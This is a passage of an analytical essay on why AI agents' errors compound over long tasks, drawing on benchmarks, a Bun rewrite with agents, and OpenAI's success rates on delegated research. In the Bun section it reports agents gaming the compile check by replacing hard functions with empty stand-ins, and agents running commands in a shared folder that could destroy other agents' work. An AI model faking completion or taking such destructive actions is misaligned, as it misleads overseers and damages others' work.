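| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

Damage clearly accumulates, but on average it slows down. These results are strong evidence that earlier errors carry over into later edits, but no evidence that they make new errors more likely. The results do not rule that out, because an average over easy and hard cases can hide what happens in a single one, as with METR's success curves. Documents that a model has already ruined cannot get much worse, while easy documents may stay intact throughout. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for some models, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60% and showed no sign of levelling off.

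The damage also occurs suddenly, which the averages don't show. About 80% of it came from single pairs of edits that lost at least 10 points, while other pairs lost almost nothing. After the first pair of edits, 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 14% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such loss. After 20 edits, 38% and 55% did. Someone who checked only the first edit would often miss the serious error. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest ones mostly altered it, and a changed quantity in a recipe is usually harder to notice than a missing ingredient.

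The results varied widely by field. 17 of the 19 models kept Python code almost intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered their scores by 6 points on average after 20 edits.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up to the study, stresses that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test with little human checking between steps. Commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and field-specific tools. The scores also measure whether content survives, not whether a user would be satisfied with the work. Models have improved quickly, too. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved only 14.7% of the content, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, preserved 71.5%.

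### Coding agents on large changes

Programming is the main practical case, because the parts of a program depend heavily on one another and researchers can test whether the result works. Newer benchmarks require much larger code changes than SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 problems need only one or two lines of new code. *SWE-Journey* (2026) introduces a benchmark whose tasks get harder each round and compares the average size of the reference solutions.

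| Benchmark | Files changed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.25 | 14 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 5.07 | 170 |
| SWE-Journey | 10.2 | 768 |

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model of September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of the problems in its public collection. Models did much worse on a separate set of problems from start-ups' private code. GPT-5 fell from 41.8% to 15.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 42.7% to 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of navigating commercial code. The models may also have seen some of the public code in training, although Deng and colleagues chose code whose licences make this less likely.

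Besides being interdependent, large changes are hard because they take more steps and require a programmer to understand more code. Comparing success rates by the number of files would not separate these causes. It would also be imprecise for the biggest changes, because SWE-bench Pro has only about 20 to 30 problems in its categories for changes of 10 or more files or at least 500 lines. A better test of premise 3 is to make agents build on their own earlier work.

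### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 rounds. In the first round of each problem, an agent writes a program from scratch, and in each later round it extends that program to meet new requirements. The agent sees the code but not its earlier conversation, so a bad design decision can affect later rounds only through the code. Hidden tests check the new features and everything that earlier rounds required.

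None of the 15 models completed a whole problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test in 29 rounds (14.8%). It passed all the tests for new requirements in 55 rounds (28.1%), but in 26 of those it failed at least one test from an earlier round. Either the agent had never got the older feature right, or it had broken it later.

Success also declined as the problems went on. Agents passed the tests for the main new features in 64.6% of rounds at the start but only 35.5% at the end. These tests do not count earlier requirements, so inherited failures of old features cannot explain the fall. The average cost of a round rose 2.2-fold. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, another 2026 benchmark, which chains agents' code together across 98 milestones. Pass rates there fell from 80% to 38%.

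The agents' earlier work may not explain all of the decline. Later requirements may be harder, and a run that crashes scores zero for all its remaining rounds. One could separate these causes by having some agents start each round from a sound program written by someone else. SlopCodeBench always carries the agent's own code forward, so it measures how agents perform under realistic conditions but not how much of the decline their earlier mistakes cause.

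Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code deteriorated. Agents tended to add new logic to already complicated functions instead of writing separate ones. In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds. The share of a program's complexity held in very complicated functions rose in 77% of agents' runs, compared with 53% of the 473 human-written projects they examined.

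The researchers' own test gives little support to the idea that messy code caused the later failures. They told agents to avoid repetitive and overcomplicated code. For GPT-5.5, this cut the share of complexity in very complicated functions from 49% to 21%, but the proportion of rounds with no failures also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Cleaner code might still improve reliability over more than eight rounds, or the instructions might have distracted the agent from the requirements.

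### Errors between cooperating agents

When several agents share a task, one agent's mistake can become another's starting point. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in a group and counted how many agents adopted it. In groups arranged as a chain, the error passed from one agent to the next. When an agent receives the same error from several others, it is more likely to adopt it. For example, if an agent has an independent 30% chance of accepting a false claim each time it receives it, receiving it from three other agents raises the chance to about 66%.

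When several agents copy a false claim from the same source, the claim can seem better supported than it is. Using more capable models may not prevent this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached almost total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that larger models give more persuasive reasons, so other agents are more likely to defer to them.

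*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of group to measure how much a group's arrangement matters, using nine models, six sets of tasks and the same computing budget for each arrangement. The "error amplification" column below estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on records of the agents' runs.

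| Arrangement | Average success | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents whose answers are joined together | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Separate agents failed 63% of tasks on average and a single agent failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the 17.2 figure does not mean that separate agents fail 17 times as often. Separate agents also don't pass errors to one another, because none of them sees the others' work. Their mistakes go straight into the combined answer because nobody compares the parts. When Kim and colleagues analysed all the results together, error amplification did not significantly predict success once they had accounted for other features such as coordination overhead.

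Whether a task's steps depended on each other mattered more. On financial analysis, where agents could study regulations, company filings and operations separately, a coordinated group scored 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the last, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Much of this loss came from agents using their limited budget on messages instead of the task. The study therefore supports the claim that interdependent work is hard to divide more strongly than the claim that errors multiply as they pass between agents.

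### Where modular design limits the damage

A modular system is made of parts that exchange information through a few fixed channels, called interfaces, and do not depend on one another's inner workings. This helps most when a new requirement or error affects only the inside of one part.

In one SlopCodeBench problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files, then must add support for JavaScript and C++ in the second round and for Go, Rust and Java in the fifth. The agent can add a language without touching the rest of the program if it has put everything specific to each language into a separate part with a common interface, but if it has scattered rules about Python throughout the program, it has to rewrite much of it each time.

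The same principle can protect documents. An agent that can open only one short chapter at a time cannot damage the others. Shorter documents were also better preserved in the DELEGATE-52 tests. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents about 1,000 tokens long, but only 59.9% of those about 10,000 tokens long. It is better to divide a document before the agent starts, though, because splitting and merging documents were among the edits that models did worst.

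Modular design is less effective against wrong results that look valid. In the clinic example, a separate part for reading dates would let a programmer correct the mistake in one place. But if that part misread 4 March as 3 April, the result would still be a real date, so it would pass through the interface and into the monthly totals without triggering an error message. Someone would also have to rerun all the later steps after correcting the mistake.

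Dividing the work among several agents does not help either if they share the assumption. Five copies of the same model, each responsible for a different part of the staffing plan, might all read 04/03 as 3 April. Their results would then agree, which could make the mistake even harder to find.

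## When mistakes can be caught and repaired

Premise 4 is that agents do not repair enough of their errors. Adding repair to the basic model shows how much would be enough. Suppose an agent errs at each step with probability e, and someone (the agent or a checker) catches and undoes a share r of these errors before they do any damage. The rate of surviving errors is then e(1 − r), and a task of n steps succeeds with probability

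P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

The table applies this to a 500-step task with an error rate of 1% per step.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 95% |

Repairing half the errors barely helps, because an average of 2.5 remain and one is enough to fail the task. On longer tasks, the agent has to repair a larger share of its errors. To succeed 78% of the time at 5,000 steps, it would have to repair 99.5% of them, compared with 95% on the shorter task.

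Checking can also introduce errors, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out. If checking spoils a correct step with probability f, the error rate becomes e(1 − r) + (1 − e)f. With r at 95%, spoiling one correct step in 1,000 cuts the chance of success in the 500-step task from 78% to 47%. Spoiling one in 100 leaves the agent slightly worse off than no checking at all. Small values of f matter because there are 99 correct steps for every wrong one.

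METR's success rates already reflect repairs made during a run, because an agent that makes a mistake and fixes it still passes. Applying a separate repair rate to these figures would therefore count some repairs twice. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons partly to models' ability to adapt to mistakes.

Repair also makes runs longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the number of operations a task requires from the number an agent performs, because repeated failures can lead an agent to perform 80 operations on a task that requires 20. A long run may therefore reflect only an agent's trouble with a short task.

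### Voting on every step

One way to repair errors is redundancy, which means doing the same step several times and comparing the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system works as follows:

1. It divides the task into single moves. For each one, a fresh call to the model supplies the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position.
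2. It discards any response that is too long or has the wrong format.
3. It repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes that answer to the next step.

To calculate the chance of success, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. If a vote is right with probability p, the right answer's lead rises by one with probability p and falls by one with probability 1 − p, until one side is k votes ahead. The right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), so the chance of getting all n steps right is

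P(success) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ⁿ

The table shows the results for a model that gets 99% of votes right.

| Required lead (k) | Wrong decisions | Success over 500 steps | Success over 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 95% | almost 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | over 99.9% | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead, k, divides the odds of a wrong decision by p/(1 − p), which is 99 here, so the task can be about 99 times longer at the same reliability. The k that a task needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of its number of steps, n. For a 95% chance of success, k must be 3 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 6 for a billion. The total number of calls grows in proportion to n ln n, only a little faster than the number of steps.

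This is affordable only if each call covers few steps. If a call covers m steps, all m must be right for its vote to count, and the cost rises in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, having each call cover 1,000 steps would make a million-step task more than 10,000 times as expensive as having each call cover one.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. It got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, but the system completed the whole puzzle without an error when each move needed a three-vote lead to be accepted.

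This result depends on three conditions, and few real tasks meet them all. One is that someone has to know how to divide the task. The researchers supplied the division and the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether the model could carry out a plan. In early trials, they also had agents vote on how to break up the multiplication of large numbers, with promising results. But voting works less well when a step has many acceptable answers, since good answers may not match.

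For voting to help, the right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its success on that step to 23%. GPT-5.2 faced a few such steps in Pushkin and Abbé's checkers puzzle.

The third condition is that votes do not share errors. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sample steps, it got no step wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted responses reduced these shared errors. Responses over about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, which suggests the model's reasoning had become muddled. The researchers propose rewording the prompt between votes or using several different models.

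Even very rare shared errors would matter at this scale. If the model usually made the same mistake on one step in 100,000, a million-step task would contain about ten such steps. On those steps, raising k would make the wrong answer more likely to win.

### Tests and the port of Bun

Tests can catch an error that every vote would share, as long as the tests don't contain the same mistake. The port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, shows how much work agents can do when tests catch their errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it. He used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He says running the model cost about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed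 a year.

He first spent three hours with the model working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust code, two looked for bugs and a fourth made corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, then found about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix.

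The next step was to run Bun's existing tests. They are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. They make more than a million checks on each main operating system. In the two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new code only when it passed every test on all six platforms, and the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

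He also corrected the process that produced the errors. When he told agents to get the code to compile, some replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject elaborate excuses for workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours. A change like this lowers the error rate, so fewer errors need repair.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions (features that used to work and now didn't), or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the agents put an essential action inside a check that Rust includes in debugging builds but leaves out of released ones, so a feature broke only in the released version. In another case, an agent left a placeholder value in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272.

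The port succeeded despite 19 regressions, because the team fixed them all and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. A pass mark of no regressions would count it as a failure. Willison (2026) found that the copy of Claude Code on his own computer was already running the Rust version.

Few jobs are this easy to check. The old program showed what the new one should do, and the team had a large collection of tests before any agent started. With weaker tests, more errors get through. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a METR study in which four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others did not fix the problem.

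The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and the study adjusted for this strictness. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes when tests judged the work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the gap shows that an agent can fix every error its tests detect and still leave serious ones.

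### Auditing each stage of a task

Where no suitable tests exist, a second agent can inspect the results. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Alibaba that divides the work among three roles. A manager keeps a record of the task and chooses the next piece of work. An executor does that piece in a fresh context, with up to 30 minutes per round. An auditor then examines the resulting files or screen but cannot change them.

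The auditor reads the executor's report but does not see its reasoning. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor has found evidence for it. This makes it harder for a false belief to pass from one stage to the next. The executor also has fewer past errors to imitate because of the fresh contexts.

The table shows the share of tasks completed with and without the system.

| Benchmark | Model | Without | With |
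|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks that mix graphical and text-based programs | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, a subset of 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The results on WeaveBench and Terminal-Bench are the most reliable, because the model and the underlying harness were the same in both columns. On OSWorld, the agents in the "without" column could take only one screen action at a time, while the new system could also use the command line. The gain for Claude Opus 4.7 is also only five tasks. None of these comparisons separates the effect of auditing from that of fresh contexts or better planning.

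Individual runs show how mistakes were repaired. In one WeaveBench task, an agent working alone found that a dialog box would not respond but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. The new system recorded the failure, and later executors collected the missing evidence another way. In another task, the lone agent made a document's headings look right but skipped the required method, and scored zero. With the new system, the executor used the required method, and the auditor checked the style of all 15 headings in the underlying file.

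All this checking can use a lot of tokens. The system used 2.3 times as many tokens as the lone agent on WeaveBench, but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. On 17 game-related tasks, Qwen 3.7-Plus used about three times as many tokens with the system as without it, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 used a third fewer and still scored higher. Ma and colleagues suggest that the stronger model needed fewer rounds to pass the audit. Gains were smaller on several kinds of short analytical problem, and some results got worse. Having an auditor reject a wrong answer does not help if the model lacks the skill to find the right one.

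### Actions that nobody can undo

An agent can't undo some errors, even if it notices them at once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the run. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. The agent can rename the account again, but once the recipient has read the message, it can't undo that.

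A few irreversible actions can limit an agent's reliability. Suppose 5 of the 500 steps in a task are irreversible, and the agent gets each of them wrong 1% of the time. Even if it repairs every other error, it fails 4.9% of the time. If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the highest acceptable failure rate is 1%, and the agent's rate is nearly five times that.

Only a check before the action can help here. A reviewer who stops nine out of ten wrong actions would reduce the failure rate to 0.5%. The review takes fairly little work because it covers only five steps, but someone must know which five they are.

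About two minutes after Sumner's agents started on the full set of files, one agent set aside unsaved changes in a folder that they all shared, another brought changes back, and then one ran a command that discards unsaved changes. A programmer working alone might use these commands every day without harm, but in a shared folder they can destroy other agents' work, so Sumner banned them. Any lost work would have been easy to redo because the original Zig files still existed. But if an agent deletes a company's live customer records and there is no backup, nobody can recreate them.

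An agent can also make a permanent mistake by doing the right steps in the wrong order. In one task that Ma and colleagues describe, the agent had to take screenshots of the errors in a spreadsheet and then fix them. Working alone, it changed the spreadsheet before it had finished taking the screenshots, which destroyed evidence that the task required.

Very few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake, so they rarely test for this kind of failure. METR also states, in the list that Witkin quotes, that few require careful use of a limited resource. An agent can usually run a faulty program, read the error message and try again. Time horizons therefore probably overstate the length of the tasks that agents can handle when the first attempt has to be right, though METR's data cannot show by how much.

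### Slow feedback and questions of judgement

Errors take more work to repair when they are found late, because the agent has to redo the steps that depended on them. Suppose an agent has an independent probability p of getting each step right, and a perfect test after every b steps detects any error in them but doesn't locate it. If the test finds an error, the agent redoes all b steps and tests them again. A task of n steps then takes n/pᵇ steps on average, including repeats. If p is 99%, a 500-step task takes about 830 steps with a test after every 50, but about 76,000 with a single test at the end.

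Important decisions often have no quick test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction. Reinforcement learning has improved models at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models therefore get less practice at such work in training, and also have fewer chances to correct themselves while doing it.

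Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November 2026 tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The second result is more relevant to repair, because an agent that cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one will miss flaws in its own reasoning, however often it rereads it. But these are only two kinds of judgement, and models may be better at judging business plans or medical cases. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

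### Checkers with the same blind spots

A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they catch 96%, and an agent that makes errors on 1% of steps completes 82% of 500-step tasks. If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer catches nothing new, and the agent completes 37%.

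In both the Bun port and LongHorizon-Harness, the checkers were normally the same model as the worker. A separate context still makes them more independent, because they have not read the reasoning that led to the mistake. Sumner's reviewing agents saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. One noticed that the code, which the compiler had accepted, released a piece of memory while another component was still using it.

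Reviewing in a separate context does not help when the model misunderstands the subject. All 19 regressions in Bun got past both the tests and the reviewing agents. Most involved the same kind of difference between Zig and Rust, so the author and the reviewers may have shared a blind spot, although human reviewers could have missed these errors too.

A checker with different knowledge is more likely to catch these mistakes. In the clinic example, a nurse who had worked there through a winter would know without looking at the dates that a forecast of 70 visits a day all year was wrong.

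### How higher stakes pay for more checking

The main objection to premise 4 is that people check important work more carefully. If an agent fails 5% of the time and a reviewer prevents 90% of those failures, the review is worth up to 4.5% of the loss from a failure. That is $45 when a failure costs $1,000, but $450,000 when it costs $10 million. So a company's most important work could end up with fewer remaining errors than its routine work, even if agents initially make more mistakes in the important work.

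Some companies already use agents with human oversight for valuable work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, for example, describes people as still central to the company's AI development. Bun had extensive tests before the port because so many other programs relied on it, and its owner could justify paying for two reviewing agents for every agent that wrote code.

Spending money can also make it possible to undo some actions that would otherwise be irreversible. A company can back up its records, rehearse a change on a copy, or release new software to a few users first. Sumner merged the Rust code before he was confident enough to release it. He then offered it as an early test version while the last Zig version remained available, so users who ran into a regression could go back.

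Extra spending helps much less when nobody will know for years whether a decision was right, or when every available checker has the same misconception. Premise 4 is most plausible for that kind of work, and least plausible for software with thorough tests and an easy way to restore the previous version.

Even where checking works, a company may not buy enough of it. A manager who overlooks rare disasters may estimate the average loss from a failure at $100,000 when it is $10 million. Under the same assumptions, the manager would pay at most $4,500 for a review that is worth $450,000.

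## Success rates on real research and professional work

Most measurements of AI agents come from tests with clear instructions and fixed scoring. In 2026, AI companies began to publish how often agents succeed at the jobs their own researchers give them. In these records, success rates also fall as tasks get longer, though less steeply than a constant error rate predicts. They also vary widely between kinds of work.

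### Messy tasks and holistic scoring

Work is messy when its goals are unclear or keep changing, the agent lacks some of the context, the work depends on other people, or no program can score the result. Missing context forces the agent to guess, which makes individual steps more likely to go wrong. Without an automatic score, the agent has fewer chances to notice and correct a wrong guess.

METR's tasks are much tidier than this. In the list that Witkin quotes, METR explains that automatic scoring limits the format of solutions, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear at first what needs doing, and people may later disagree about whether it was done well.

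Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original 2025 study. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially under holistic scoring, in which a grader judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

METR measured that drop by having open-source maintainers review AI-written bug fixes. The maintainers' acceptance rate, adjusted for their strictness, was about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on automatic tests, according to The Decoder. They did not know which fixes came from people. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, their complaints shifted from code that failed to code that worked but was badly written. These models are now old, but the study shows that code that passes automatic tests can still fail or be badly written, and only the failures are the kind of error that matters for compounding.

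### OpenAI's records of delegated research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on real work. Its researchers give coding agents tasks ranging from answering technical questions to writing training software. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed such tasks on their own.

| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
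| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Longer tasks failed more often in both months, as premise 2 predicts. But these estimates are rougher than METR's, which rest mostly on timed human attempts and a scoring rule for each task. For its first report, in September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a human would probably have taken. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could find and left out uncertain cases.

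Leaving out uncertain cases can change the success rate considerably. If the classifier can judge only 70 of 100 tasks, and 35 of those succeeded, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Messy tasks are probably the hardest to judge, so the published rates may mainly describe tidier tasks.

The September report also found that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. If agents complete 60 of 100 long tasks and people intervene in 33 of those, the agents complete only 27 alone. An intervention doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake, since a researcher may also add information or change the goal. But OpenAI concluded that agents needed significant steering, especially on complex tasks, which suggests that people did much of the error correction.

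The November figures count only success without intervention. They also use an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so they do not continue the September series.

### How delegation affects the trend

The rise from 23% to 46% does not necessarily mean that agents became twice as good at the same work. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. People who use agents every day learn what the agents do well and give them more of that work.

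Two of OpenAI's rates show how large this effect could be. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. If researchers delegated the two kinds of work in equal numbers, the average would be 52%. If monitoring made up three-quarters of the tasks, the average would be about 66%, without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring was one of the categories whose use grew most noticeably between January and August.

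As agents improve, people also try them on more ambitious jobs, which lowers the measured success rate and hides some of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a 2026 study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found a nearly tenfold increase since the start of the year in the share of individual users who submit at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Sorting tasks by length removes part of the effect on success rates, but a four-hour task that researchers delegated in October could still be harder than one they delegated in March.

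Better models almost certainly explain some of the rise, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. To find out how much, the company would have to give its March and October agents the same tasks.

### A comparison with simple compounding

A rough calculation, which is not OpenAI's, checks whether these figures fit a constant hazard rate. If we assume that tasks in the longer group take twice as long on average as those in the shorter group, an agent with a constant hazard rate would succeed on the longer tasks at the square of its rate on the shorter ones.

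| Month | Success on 2 to 4 hours | Constant hazard predicts for 4 to 8 hours | OpenAI's estimate for 4 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 35% |

Success fell more slowly than simple compounding predicts in both months. The agents may have repaired more of their mistakes on longer tasks, or been less likely to make new ones once they understood the problem, but at least three other explanations fit equally well.

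The time estimates may be inaccurate. If some three-hour jobs end up in the longer group and some five-hour jobs in the shorter one, the groups will look more alike than they are. Researchers may also be choosier about long tasks, giving an agent only those that seem especially suitable.

The third possibility is that the agents could not do some of the tasks at all. The October figures fit a constant hazard almost exactly if this was true of about 40% of the tasks in each group. The agents would then have completed 76% of the remaining short tasks and 58% of the remaining long ones, and 58% is the square of 76%. METR saw a similar split when GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's medium-length tasks.

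### Differences between kinds of work

The success rates OpenAI reports vary much more by kind of work than by task length. The table combines OpenAI's summary with two more rates from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November findings.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
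| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

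The gap between the best and worst kinds of work is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 points between the two length groups in October. Length could still explain some of this gap if monitoring tasks are usually short and coding tasks usually long. But if typical tasks in the two length groups take three and six hours, a log-logistic curve like METR's that passes through the two October figures implies that coding tasks would need to be nearly 40 times as long as monitoring tasks to explain all of it. That would mean about 12 hours for coding tasks and 19 minutes for monitoring tasks.

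Interdependence plausibly explains part of the gap. An agent monitoring a training run checks measurements as they arrive, and misreading one need not affect how it reads the next. Code for serving a model, by contrast, has many parts that must work together. But the agents may also have seen fewer examples of such code, or the researchers may have explained it less fully.

It is less clear from the breakdown whether agents do worst where errors do the most damage. A mistake in serving code could disrupt a product, but a monitor that misses a fault could let a company waste days of expensive computing.

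OpenAI's September report describes research as a chain in which every part has to work. Researchers must design an improvement, write tests for it, build the systems to try it at scale, catch the bugs and add it to a main training run. If a project needed one monitoring task, one launch and one piece of serving code, and the outcomes were independent, an agent with the success rates in the table would complete all three without help 7% of the time.

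Errors can also spread from one finished piece of research to another. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers*, 2026). It also revised 14 others that day. The error was found quickly, but only after publication, and mathematics is one of the easiest fields in which to check a finished argument.

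Researchers still value the agents despite these failures. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The break-even formula explains how agents that fail so often can still be useful. At a success rate of 46%, an agent is worth using as long as a failure loses less than 85% of what a success gains. A failed attempt at a script may waste little more than computing time and the minutes a researcher spends looking at it.

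A failed attempt does more harm when the failure isn't obvious at a glance. TechRadar notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. Researchers also complained to OpenAI about low-quality output that they have to review closely before using it in larger experiments.

### Naam's case that real horizons last minutes

If agents succeed at about half of three-hour tasks, the tasks they can do reliably must be much shorter. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 essay, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that they are far shorter than METR's graph implies. He uses Google's and OpenAI's internal data to estimate their agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about nine minutes for Google's agents and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, from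 early 2026, was four hours.

For his main comparison, Naam extrapolates to newer models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data, and roughly six hours, which is 41 times as long as the one in Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, overestimated the real horizons more than a hundredfold.

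The nine-hour and six-hour figures are predictions that METR has not confirmed by measurement. The gap is large even when using the four hours that METR did measure, which is 15 times OpenAI's horizon and about 27 times Google's.

A separate calculation from OpenAI's October figures gives a similar result to Naam's. With the same typical lengths of three and six hours, a log-logistic curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of 17 minutes. A Weibull curve gives nearly the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of 10 minutes. The 80% horizons are much shorter because success rises only slowly as tasks get shorter. Both also depend on extending a curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two data points, so the agreement suggests only that Naam's estimate is reasonable.

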